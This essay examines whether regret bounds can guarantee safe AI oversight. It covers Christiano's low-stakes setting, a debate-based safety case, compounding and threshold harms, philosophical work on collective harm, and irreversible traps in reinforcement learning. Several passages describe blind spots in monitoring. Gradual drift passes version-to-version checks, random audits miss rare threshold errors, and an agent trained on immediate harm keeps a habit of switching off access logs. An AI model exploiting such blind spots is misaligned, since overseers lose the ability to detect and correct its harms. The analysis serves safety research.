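# Compounding harms and the limits of per-action regret bounds in AI oversight

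## How regret arguments add up harm

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on how much worse a learning system does, over a whole run of decisions, than a reference policy would have done in its place. Regret bounds come from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory. Some AI safety researchers have used them to argue about oversight, meaning how people can keep AI systems in check when they cannot judge every action perfectly. Roughly, they assume that no single action can do more than a small amount of harm, and that the developer keeps retraining the system on what it has done. They argue that the total harm is then at most the number of wrong actions times the most harm one wrong action can do, and that retraining keeps the number of wrong actions low.

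Some harms compound rather than adding up in this way. One error can make the next one worse or more likely, and several errors together can do damage that none of them would do alone. Whether compounding harms defeat the argument depends on exactly what the sum contains, and working that out requires looking at the theory in some detail.

### Learning during deployment

In online learning, a system learns while it is in use. It makes a decision, receives feedback on the loss the decision caused, adjusts, and goes on to the next case. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the examples a system is trained on come from the same source as the ones it is later used on. Online learning makes no assumption about where the cases come from, and an adversary may even pick them to make the system fail. The practical counterpart is online training, in which a developer keeps retraining a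 deployed system on the decisions it faces.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. Total loss alone is a poor measure of a system, because even the best system would have a high total after a run of hard cases. Theorists therefore use regret, which is the system's total loss minus the total loss a reference policy (often called a comparator in textbooks) would have had on the same cases.

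Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an adversary secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the square of the error. The reference policy always guesses the single number that would have given the lowest total loss over all the rounds, which nobody can know until the end. A simple strategy is to guess 0.5 first and then the average of all the numbers so far. If the adversary picks 1, 1 and 0, the player guesses 0.5, 1 and 1, for a total loss of 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25. The best fixed guess was 2/3, with a total loss of about 0.67, so the regret is the difference, about 0.58. Orabona proves that with this strategy the regret after T rounds never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, whatever the adversary does. After a million rounds that limit is about 59, or less than 0.0001 per round.

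A bound like this is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps. Many bounds in the field grow with √T, which is faster than a logarithm but still sublinear. Regret of exactly √T is 100 after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step. The average excess error approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the learner ends up doing as well, on average, as the best fixed strategy. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives this as the reason for wanting sublinear regret. The total still rises, which an advertiser predicting clicks can accept, but the total matters more than the average when the concern is accumulating damage.

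The theory also requires losses to stay within a fixed range. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* explains that without a limit, an adversary could make the first loss so much larger than the later ones that good decisions afterwards could not make up for it.

### The low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to AI safety in April 2021. He defined a setting as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people need only care about the system's average behavior over periods far longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This is a strong condition because it requires, for example, that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources before retraining changes their behavior. A setting is high-stakes if a few decisions can do unacceptable damage before retraining.

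The horizon, T, is the total number of steps. The latency, k, is the number of steps between an action and the retraining that takes it into account, so the system that decides at step t + k has learned from everything up to step t.

The one-step loss of an action is how much it worsens the expected final outcome, assuming that at every later step the system acts as an aligned system would (one that does what its developers intend). The stakes bound, ρ, is the largest one-step loss possible at any step, in any situation the system can reach. One-step loss includes long-run consequences. For example, an agent that deletes the only backup of a working database does no immediate harm, meaning damage that an overseer can see at the time, but the one-step loss includes the chance that the database fails next month.

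Christiano's goal for the low-stakes setting is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition and its condition that ρk must be small relative to the total value at stake. ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it.

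A developer has less to worry about in a low-stakes setting. Ordinarily she has to ask whether the training objective rewards the right behavior, and whether a system that behaves well in training will keep doing so on inputs unlike any it has seen (researchers call this change of inputs distribution shift). To rule out failures on such inputs, she would have to anticipate rare and strange cases. In a low-stakes setting she can wait for them to occur. The system may handle a new kind of input badly for a while, but the new cases then enter the training data and its behavior changes. Each mistake does at most ρ harm, so the whole episode does little harm. Good average performance on the inputs that actually occur is enough, and the developer can concentrate on the objective. The low-stakes assumption concerns the system's environment and does not require the system to have good intentions.

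Christiano described how a low-stakes setting can still go wrong. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what the AI system is doing, such a world can still deteriorate piece by piece. His scheme counts this as a failure of the objective, since a perfect objective would have scored every piece by its true effect on the final outcome. He also granted that nobody can compute those true effects, because feedback on some decisions comes only years later. The realistic goal is to do as well as an aligned system in expectation, according to the best judgment available at the time.

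### What the proofs cover

The √T in Christiano's target comes from theorems about convex losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The graph then never falls below its tangent line at the learner's current position. This lets theorists replace arbitrary convex losses with straight-line ones, which are much easier to handle.

The standard method, online gradient descent, moves the learner's parameters a small step downhill after each case. Small steps make the learner slow to reach good parameters, and large steps make it overreact to every new case. With step size η, slowness costs at most D²/(2η) and overreaction at most ηG²T/2, where D is the greatest distance between two possible settings of the parameters and G is the steepest slope. Choosing η = D/(G√T) balances the costs, and they add up to GD√T. *Less Regret via Online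 Conditioning* (2010) gives a bound of this order and notes that it holds even when an adversary picks the losses. For convex losses in general nobody can improve on the root: according to *An Efficient Interior-Point Method for Online Convex Optimization* (2023), the smallest regret that any method can guarantee in the worst case is itself of order √T. (The guessing game gets away with a logarithm because squared error is curved everywhere.)

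Delayed feedback increases regret, though by less than Christiano's formula allows for. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) reports that a version of online gradient descent for delayed feedback has regret on the order of the square root of the total delay. If each of T steps waits k steps for its feedback, the total delay is kT, so regret grows with √(kT) rather than Christiano's k√T.

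Modern AI systems are neural networks, and their losses are not convex in the parameters. The theorem therefore no longer applies, because training that lowers the loss step by step may end at a local minimum far above the lowest possible loss. Christiano acknowledged this and offered a heuristic argument instead. He reasoned that if training fails to find the best parameters, the failure holds back aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair reference policy is the best system that training can find. Anyone who proposes an alignment method also already has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. The choice of reference policy seems to me the weak point of this argument.

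The weak point is the choice of reference policy. A developer who could instead leave the work to people or to an older system needs to know how the new system compares with those alternatives, and low regret against the best learnable system does not show this.

Regret proofs exist for neural networks under conditions far from practice. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds for deep networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values. Its guarantee that such networks can fit arbitrary labels on n different inputs requires layers whose width grows with at least the 24th power of n. For ten inputs, that factor alone is 10²⁴. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) gives a bound on average regret that falls as 1/√T, but only down to a floor.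 The floor shrinks with the fourth root of the network's width, so halving it takes a network sixteen times as wide. Real networks may well do better than this floor, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Experiments have to fill the gap, and Christiano wrote in 2021 that he would revise his view if they went against him. One recent result goes somewhat against him. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models keep their ability to learn through very long training. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) per language in each cycle. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the cycles never included, and measured how quickly it improved. Every model eventually became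 slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and a model of 83 million parameters only after the seventh. The decline generally began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than in proportion to model size. The decline also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant, so it did not depend on abrupt switches between languages.

If deployed systems behave the same way, each new shift in the inputs will be harder to adapt to than the one before, and the average regret may not keep falling. But these models are tiny by current standards, and they predicted text and took no actions. The largest one also got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5 percent on the researchers' measure, before it got worse. A developer could perhaps avoid the problem by starting again from a fresh model, but this would increase latency.

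### The errors that training leaves behind

Christiano's target assumes a perfect objective, but Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute allow for an imperfect one. Their paper sketches a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting) for an AI company that uses an agent for AI research inside a sealed data center. They do not think current techniques could make the argument strong.

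In the sketch, the developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI players argue over whether an answer is right, a human judge (or a model that imitates one) decides, and training rewards the players based on that decision. The rules should make honesty the winning strategy. If everything works, the trained agent gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. During deployment, the debates continue for every answer and action, and the developer retrains the agent every k steps. This should keep the error rate in deployment, ε, from rising past a limit somewhat above ε′.

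For most of the paper Buhl and colleagues treat outcomes as simply acceptable or unacceptable, and they argue separately that their setting can tolerate the remaining errors. In a footnote they suggest a continuous form for the overall claim, a regret bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The adaptation term, ρk√T, comes from Christiano. It covers mistakes the system makes while still learning, which retraining later removes. The residual term, ρε′T, covers mistakes that persist because the training signal does not mark them as mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random slips to average out over training, but a systematic bias does not. If judges reliably fall for a kind of bad argument, more training only makes the agent better at producing it. The agent therefore errs at a steady rate, about ε′T times in T steps. Each error adds at most ρ to the total, so the residual term grows linearly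 with T.

Dividing the bound by T gives an average harm per action of at most ρk/√T + ρε′, up to constants. As T grows, ρk/√T goes to zero but ρε′ stays constant, so the regret bound is no longer sublinear. Similarly, a lemma by Chen and colleagues shows that if every loss falls short of convexity by up to some fixed slack, the regret bound increases by that slack times T. Any persistent flaw that adds a little regret at each step will produce a linear term.

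### The two terms in numbers

To compare the terms, suppose everything the system could destroy is worth 1 in total, and ignore constant factors. Let ρ = 10⁻⁶, so that the worst single action destroys a millionth of that value, and let k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01.

| Steps (T) | Adaptation term (ρk√T) | Errors that training leaves (ε′T) | Residual term (ρε′T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.001 | 100 | 0.0001 |
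| 10⁶ | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10⁸ | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

After a million steps the terms are equal, at one percent of the total value each. In general they are equal at T = (k/ε′)², which does not depend on ρ, and beyond that point the residual term is larger. After a hundred million steps the residual term reaches 1. The bound is then consistent with losing all the value, so it guarantees nothing, even though no single action has become more dangerous and the agent is still right 99 percent of the time. At one action per second, a single agent takes about three years to reach 10⁸ steps, while a thousand copies together take about 28 hours.

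The small latency in this example is generous. Because k counts steps, not hours, an agent that acts once a second and is retrained once a day has a latency of 86,400. After a million steps, the adaptation term is about 86, on a scale where everything is worth 1. The tighter expression from the theory of delayed feedback, ρ√(kT), gives 0.29, which is meaningful because it is below 1 but still too high to be reassuring.

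These results change if the value at stake grows with T. If every step adds a millionth to the total, the value is 1 after 10⁶ steps and 100 after 10⁸. At 10⁸ steps, the adaptation term is 0.1 percent of the total and still shrinking as a share, while the residual term stays at one percent however long the system runs. Christiano had this kind of case in mind when he remarked that the shortfall eventually becomes small if a system runs for long enough. This fits a help desk reasonably well, since each conversation adds a small amount of value and a botched answer spoils only that conversation. It fits badly where the system can wear down a fixed stock, such as an archive, a power grid or the public's trust in a court. The growing total also helps only if ρ stays constant. If a developer puts a successful system in charge of increasingly valuable things, the worst single action also becomes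 more harmful, and when ρ rises in proportion to the total value, the shares are exactly those in the table.

Every figure here comes from counting errors and multiplying by ρ. The product is a ceiling on the harm only if ρ bounds the harm from each error in every situation the system can reach, including situations caused by its own earlier errors. Retraining must also remain possible, and the people who judge the system's work must remain as able to judge it as they were at the start. Developers have to choose a value for ρ beforehand, and most of what they can observe is immediate harm.

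## Why the total can exceed what single errors seem to cost

How much harm an error does often depends on which other errors the system has made. Suppose a company keeps two copies of its customer records, and an AI agent with access to both deletes one by mistake. The company still has the other copy. If the agent later deletes that one too, the records are gone. Either deletion alone would have done no harm, so adding up their separate harms gives zero, although the company has lost the full value of the records.

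Let S be a set of errors and H(S) the harm they do together, with H = 0 when there are no errors. Harm is additive if, for every S, H(S) equals the sum of what each error in S would do alone. It is superadditive for a set of errors if H(S) is greater than that sum, as with the two deletions, and subadditive if H(S) is smaller. A help desk that botches its answers to two unrelated customers does additive harm. An agent that posts the same password on two public websites does subadditive harm, because the company has to change the password after the first leak anyway.

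The order of the deletions makes no difference, but some harm is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the order or history of errors and not only on how many of each kind occurred. Suppose a company backs up its database every night, overwriting the previous backup. One day the agent wipes a table by mistake and also starts a backup that nobody asked for. After the wipe alone, staff could restore last night's copy and re-enter the day's changes. The extra backup alone would do no harm. If the backup comes first, staff only have to redo the few minutes of work done between the backup and the wipe. If the wipe comes first, the backup overwrites the last good copy with an empty table, and the company loses the table permanently. The set of errors is the same in both cases, so describing this harm requires a function of sequences instead of H(S).

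### The telescoping sum

Christiano adds up losses one action at a time, but because of how he defines those losses, his argument still holds when harm is superadditive.

Let V(0) be the expected final utility if the system acts as an aligned system would at every step. Let V(t) be the expected final utility once the system has taken its first t actions, whatever they were, if it acts as an aligned system would from then on. After the last step there is nothing left to do, so V(T) is the utility the system actually achieved. The regret is the shortfall, V(0) − V(T). Subtracting and adding every value in between changes nothing, so

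V(0) − V(T) = [V(0) − V(1)] + [V(1) − V(2)] + … + [V(T−1) − V(T)].

This is called a telescoping sum because everything between the two ends cancels. Each bracket is the one-step loss of one action. For example, V(1) and V(2) both include the system's actual first action and assume good behavior from step 3 onward. They differ only in the second action, which is the aligned system's choice in V(1) and the system's actual choice in V(2). (One line of Christiano's post subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the regret negative.) Where chance plays a part, V also changes with luck between steps, but because V is an expectation, these changes average out and the sum equals the expected shortfall.

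The derivation does not require harm to be additive. When the agent deletes the two copies of the records, the one-step loss is zero for the first deletion and the records' full value for the second. In the backup example, if the wipe comes first, its loss is a day's work, and the loss from the backup is then the rest of the table. If the backup comes first, its loss is zero, and the loss from the wipe is a few minutes' work. The one-step losses always add up to the right total because each action's loss already reflects everything that came before it.

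The same sum appears in moral philosophy. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes a 1971 passage in which Allan Gibbard considers "gas cheats", people whose extra use strains a gas system. Gibbard counts the effect of one cheat in a world with no others, then the effect of adding a second, and so on. If all the cheats together cause a calamity, at least one of these effects must be bad.

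The identity requires a single number for the value of each possible history. The philosopher Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that two outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A series of changes can then leave things worse than they were at the start, even though no single change made them worse.

It also needs a last step. Hedden imagines infinitely many people who each face a switch. If only finitely many of them flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone spends it in hell. Now suppose a single agent faces the switches one after another. Each flip has a one-step loss of zero, because good behavior afterwards would keep the number of flips finite. But if the agent flips them all, everyone goes to hell. Real deployments end, but something similar happens when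 an agent keeps putting off a necessary repair. Each delay has a one-step loss of zero if the repair could still be made at the next opportunity, so the whole loss is counted at the last opportunity.

For a finite run, the one-step losses add up exactly to the total harm, so if none of them exceeds ρ, total harm cannot exceed ρ times the number of wrong actions. The calculation goes wrong when a developer uses a ρ that bounds the loss in some situations but not in others the system can reach, or when the overseer scores something other than one-step loss.

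### A threshold and a rising curve

Both of the following cases are illustrative. As before, everything the system could destroy is worth 1.

In the first case, errors do no harm until the Z-th one, which destroys everything. Let Z be 1,000. The first 999 errors each have a one-step loss of zero, which is correct because all would have been well if the system had made no further errors. The thousandth has a one-step loss of 1. The system can reach a situation where it has already made 999 errors, so ρ is 1. The ceiling on harm from 1,000 errors is therefore 1,000 times the value of everything there is, which is valid but useless as a limit.

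Audits do not help much here. A developer who reviews a random one percent of the errors sees about ten of them and has a 99 percent chance of missing the only one that did damage. Even a flawless review of the first 999 would find no loss. V does not reveal the danger either. It is calculated as if the system will behave well from now on, so after 999 errors it still equals its starting value. But if the system errs in one percent of its actions and has 500 actions left, the chance of at least one more error is over 99 percent.

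In the second case, n errors do a total harm of (n/1000)². The first error does a millionth of a unit of harm. Multiplying that by 100 gives an estimate of 0.0001 for 100 errors, but the actual total is 0.01, a hundred times as much. The one-step loss of the n-th error is (2n − 1)/1,000,000, so the hundredth error's loss is 199 times the first's.

A curve of this shape arises when errors interact in pairs. Suppose each error does a millionth of a unit of harm by itself and each pair adds two millionths, perhaps because two wrong database entries together support a false conclusion that neither would support alone. A hundred errors form 4,950 pairs, which account for 99 percent of the harm.

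A correct ρ is far more useful here than in the threshold case. If the system makes at most 1,000 errors, ρ is about 0.002 and the ceiling is about 2, while the true harm is 1. But the developer has to know how ρ grows. If she ran a trial with ten errors, the largest one-step loss she could have seen was 19 millionths, less than a hundredth of the value she needs. The trial would at least have hinted at the growth, since the losses rise steadily from the start, whereas in the threshold case every loss is zero in a trial with fewer than 1,000 errors.

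### Immediate harm and one-step loss

An overseer can also go wrong when harm is perfectly additive. Suppose an agent switches off a server's access log to save disk space. Suppose too, again for illustration, that the server has a two percent chance of a break-in over the next year, and that a break-in would do an extra 0.001 of damage without the log. The immediate harm is zero, but the one-step loss is 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. If the agent does this on 50,000 servers, the expected harm is 1. A developer who trains the agent on immediate harm may well achieve low regret only by that measure. Retraining will leave the habit in place because it was never scored as an error.

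The obvious remedy is to score one-step loss. Since nobody can compute it exactly, as Christiano conceded, the overseer has only estimates, and

true shortfall = sum of estimated losses + sum of (true loss − estimated loss).

Training can reduce the estimated losses, but the gaps between true and estimated losses remain. As with a debate judge's errors, random gaps mostly cancel, but a consistent bias adds up. If the overseer underestimates the loss from every action by a ten-millionth of the total value, ten million actions can lose all of that value.

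When harm is superadditive, meaning that errors make each other worse, an overseer who estimates what each error would do alone will underestimate the total. In the quadratic case, she would score 100 errors at 0.0001 in total and miss 99 percent of the harm, even though she judged each one correctly as a first error. To do better, she needs to know how many errors came before, which is why some methods for tracking accumulated harm add the history to the description of the current state. She also has to count lost opportunities for repair, especially when an action leads into a trap, a state from which no later action can restore what was lost.

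### Harms too small to notice

An overseer who understands one-step loss may still be unable to see it. Moral philosophers have long argued about harms that seem to vanish when each act is considered alone, and much of the debate goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* restates two of his cases. In one, ten thousand people each contribute a pint of water, which is shared equally among ten thousand thirsty men in a desert. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, which he cannot feel. In the other, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim cannot feel the effect of any single notch, but together they put him in agony.

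Parfit held that harms nobody can perceive may still count. He also proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. Nefsky objects that this does not explain why an act belongs to the set. For example, if a torturer turns a dial up one notch and this makes no difference, the proposal does not explain why that turn is one of the acts that together did the harm.

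Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that the torture case is possible as described. Suppose someone asks the victim at each setting whether he is in pain. At zero he answers no. If no notch made any difference to how he felt, he would still answer no at the thousandth setting, where he is plainly in agony. His answer has to change at some point, so at least one notch makes a difference to how he feels. The change may be slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next.

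Kagan accepts that comparing neighboring settings directly may never reveal the difference between them. The victim may notice it only by comparing each setting with a third, such as no current at all. Hedden makes the related point that if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be as painful as the first. But each setting can be indistinguishable from the one before even when the last is easy to distinguish from the first.

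Nefsky has resisted this argument. According to Hedden, she says Kagan dismisses the puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Hedden replies that a notch can make the pain slightly worse without there being a sharp line between "not painful" and "painful". In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky also argues that a small change in the cause of a harm need not change the harm. For example, one person's emissions might raise the sea by a trillionth of a meter without flooding anyone who would otherwise have stayed dry.

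The logical point matters to an overseer whichever side is right about pain. Suppose she cannot detect a change of less than one percent in an agent's behavior, and each weekly update shifts the behavior by 0.4 percent in the same direction. If she compares each version with the one before, every update passes, and after a year the behavior has drifted by about 21 percent. She can detect the drift in the third week if she compares each version with the original instead. Small differences in frequency also take a lot of data to detect. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of ten percent from one of eleven percent takes about 15,000 observations of each.

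### Thresholds in an unknown place

Kagan concludes that all the troubling cases involve thresholds. His main example is a shopper who wonders whether buying one chicken affects how many chickens suffer on factory farms. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, so a purchase probably changes nothing, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected effect is one more chicken suffering. This is true for any crate size, because with m chickens to a crate, the shopper has a 1 in m chance of affecting m chickens. The expected harm of one purchase therefore equals the average harm of all of them, provided the shopper has no special information about where the threshold is.

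In the threshold case above, this reasoning counts each error as a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying everything, or an expected loss of 0.001. A thousand errors then add up to a loss of 1, which is correct.

Kagan adds that if exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying at home, including those who bought early. If 67 people buy, none of them could have prevented anything, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. So adding up the harm each person could have avoided, if everyone else had acted the same, does not give the total. The table applies this to the two illustrative cases. Each row measures the harm of every error in one way and adds up the results.

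| Price of each error | Threshold at 1,000, with 1,000 errors | Threshold at 1,000, with 1,500 errors | Quadratic harm, 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would do alone | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| What removing it alone would have saved | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0199 |
| Its one-step loss | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Actual total harm | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

If an investigator takes each error in turn and asks whether the damage would have happened without it, she is using the second row. After 1,500 errors, she would find no single error responsible.

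Dividing the total by the number of errors gives shares that add up to it, but Kagan rejects this as a measure of what an act does. He cites a case from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. Crediting each person with five lives would give the fifth a reason to stay when he could have saved somebody else. The average is useful only as an expected value, for someone who does not know where the threshold lies.

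Budolfson argues that people usually know more than that. He describes a man named Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. A buyer who knows this should expect her purchase to have essentially no effect on production, because the chance that exactly 18,001 people buy that month is far smaller than 1 in 5,000. If she had relied on averaging, she would have expected roughly one extra shirt. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes to dog food plants. He thinks the distance from the present situation to the nearest tipping point matters most.

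Hedden answers that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. To know that a purchase is harmless, the shopper would have to know roughly where the threshold is and how many other people will buy. Budolfson stipulates both for the T-shirts. Hedden says that nobody, not even an industry expert, has that information about the world's chicken supply, and that small changes in profit can affect investment for years. Voting is different because people know roughly how close the race is from polls. Hedden concedes that even someone who knows neither number should not use the average if the two are correlated, as they would be if Richard had set up his business so that demand never came near the threshold.

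Budolfson has also raised a difficulty about timing, which Nefsky takes up in her paper on climate change. If a car journey pushes emissions past some threshold, the rest of the world's emissions would have done so a moment later anyway. Nefsky adds that the journey does make a lasting difference if emissions peak exactly at the threshold, which she thinks is possible but very unlikely. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a reply to one of her survey articles, reports that she more generally doubts appeals to expected value when either the chance of making a difference or the difference itself is extremely small.

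### When averaging works for an AI system

Averaging is safest when a system crosses many small thresholds during a run. Suppose every thousandth error does 0.001 of damage. A run with 100,000 errors crosses a hundred thresholds and does 0.1 of damage, or a millionth per error. Counting each error as a millionth can put the total off by at most 0.001, the damage from one threshold, wherever the run stops. Kagan's butcher, who orders crate after crate, is in this position.

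It also works when every error carries the same chance of disaster, regardless of how many came before. Kagan mentions this possibility in a footnote. An agent that opens unknown email attachments might be an example, if each attachment has the same small chance of carrying a destructive virus.

A single threshold that destroys everything is much less suitable, even when nobody knows where it is. Suppose it is equally likely to be at any number of errors from 1 to 1,000. At the start, every error has an expected loss of 0.001. But each harmless error rules out one possible location, which raises the expected loss from the next error, as the table shows. The last column is for a developer who thinks it equally likely that no threshold exists.

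| Harmless errors so far | Threshold certainly between 1 and 1,000 | Even odds that there is no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| 990 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.001 |

In the middle column, the average harm per error of 0.001 was correct at the start, but ρ is still 1 because the system can reach the bottom row. Averaging can give the expected harm of a whole run without giving a safe value for ρ. In the last column, ρ never rises above 0.001 because every harmless error also makes it more likely that there is no threshold. That low value depends entirely on the developer's starting beliefs, since a threshold at 1,000 would also produce a record of 999 harmless errors.

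Budolfson's objection also applies to AI systems. Engineers often know roughly how much a system can tolerate, and they build in a margin that keeps ordinary errors far from the limit. In those cases, averaging overstates the danger. But many kinds of damage accumulate, unlike Richard's sales, which start again from zero every month. If nobody repairs the errors, an agent that errs in one percent of its actions reaches a threshold of 1,000 errors after about 100,000 actions. At one action per second, this takes one agent about 28 hours and a thousand copies working together less than two minutes. A developer who relies on a margin therefore has to know whether anything restores it, and how quickly.

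Averaging also makes it hard to distinguish occasional from habitual behavior. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives an SUV for pleasure most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. If a trip by each woman produces the same emissions, the two trips have the same expected harm. If one is wrong on those grounds, so is the other, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict. An overseer who scores actions one at a time has a similar problem, because each skipped safety check gets the same score whether the agent skips it once a month or every minute.

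Budolfson's point about timing is less of a problem for a developer than for a driver, because the driver controls only her own journeys, while the developer controls the policy behind all of a system's actions. Suppose an agent takes 150,000 actions, errs in one percent of them, and faces the threshold of 1,000 errors. It will make about 1,500 errors and destroy everything. If the developer halves the error rate, the agent will make about 750 errors and do no harm, even though preventing any one of the original 1,500 would have saved nothing.

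## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Retraining improves a system's later decisions, but after some mistakes better decisions no longer help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. That second state is a trap. (Lock-in differs from a trap because leaving remains possible in principle.)

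Now suppose there is another environment in which a and b are swapped, and the agent does not know which of the two it is in. Its first action determines all its later reward. If it picks at random, it loses about half the total reward on average in both environments, and if it favors one action, it does worse than that in one of them. No algorithm can therefore have sublinear regret in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) calls its version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. An untried action might lead to either, so the agent can neither ignore it nor safely try it.

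### Three ways to assume recovery

Most theorems about regret avoid the problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any mistake. Some do this by dividing time into episodes that each start afresh, as a chess program starts a new game after losing. A trap can then ruin at most the rest of one episode. This assumption suits games and simulations, but Kosoy points out that it does not suit a spacecraft or a surgical robot if no simulation captures the physical world well enough to train in.

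Another way is to assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of a machine that goes down a steep slope and may be unable to climb back up. According to that paper, essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions violates the assumption. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) adds that violating it is unusually dangerous. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but an algorithm designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically in a world that has them, because its designers left out the possibility of catastrophic failure.

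A regret bound can miss an irreversible mistake, least obviously when the theorist measures regret only on the states that the learner itself brought about. At each step, the theorist compares the agent with a reference policy placed in the same state, ignoring whether that policy would have reached it. An agent already in Hell, a state it cannot leave and where every action is equally bad, therefore scores as optimal. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Orabona's guessing game also compares the player and the reference policy on the same cases, but this is harmless there because a bad guess affects only its own round.

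An agent may even have to be reckless to score well in this sense. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind, if they work in a wide enough range of environments, keep exploring and so eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues prove a related theorem about agents that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to end up acting optimally from wherever they are. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so if no course of action in its actual environment earns nearly the maximum reward forever, every event that anyone could name will eventually either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. For example, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. They argue that for a capable agent in the real world, becoming unable to destroy itself would also mean a huge loss of other abilities.

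Christiano's definition of one-step loss handles traps correctly. In Heaven or Hell, with a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the step into Hell has a one-step loss of T − 1 and every later action has a loss of zero, so the losses add up to the correct total. But ρ is then nearly as large as the total reward at stake, so the ceiling is as useless as in the threshold case. If the overseer instead scores each action by the reward it brings in the agent's current situation, the same run has a regret of zero.

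### Learning from an advisor

An agent cannot safely find traps by trial and error, so it needs another source of information. Kosoy lets it hand over any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small chance of taking the best action. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's habits. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to how likely that hypothesis now seems, and plans the best actions under it. Before acting, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not dropped. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps, and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates the decision, learns from the result and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

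Kosoy proves that regret grows with the 3/4 power of the planning horizon and that the number of delegations grows with its 1/4 power, so planning ten thousand times further ahead multiplies delegations by about ten. The agent can also outperform its advisor, who may take the best action only rarely. But the proof requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops most of these restrictions. Its agent considers a huge range of possible worlds. An agent that is 95 percent pessimistic takes the worlds it considers most probable until their combined probability reaches 95 percent, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It lets a mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

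"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that for any event in a very broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it. The proof uses a possible world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until the event happens, both worlds fit the agent's observations equally well. A pessimistic enough agent therefore continues to treat the second world as possible and avoids the event.

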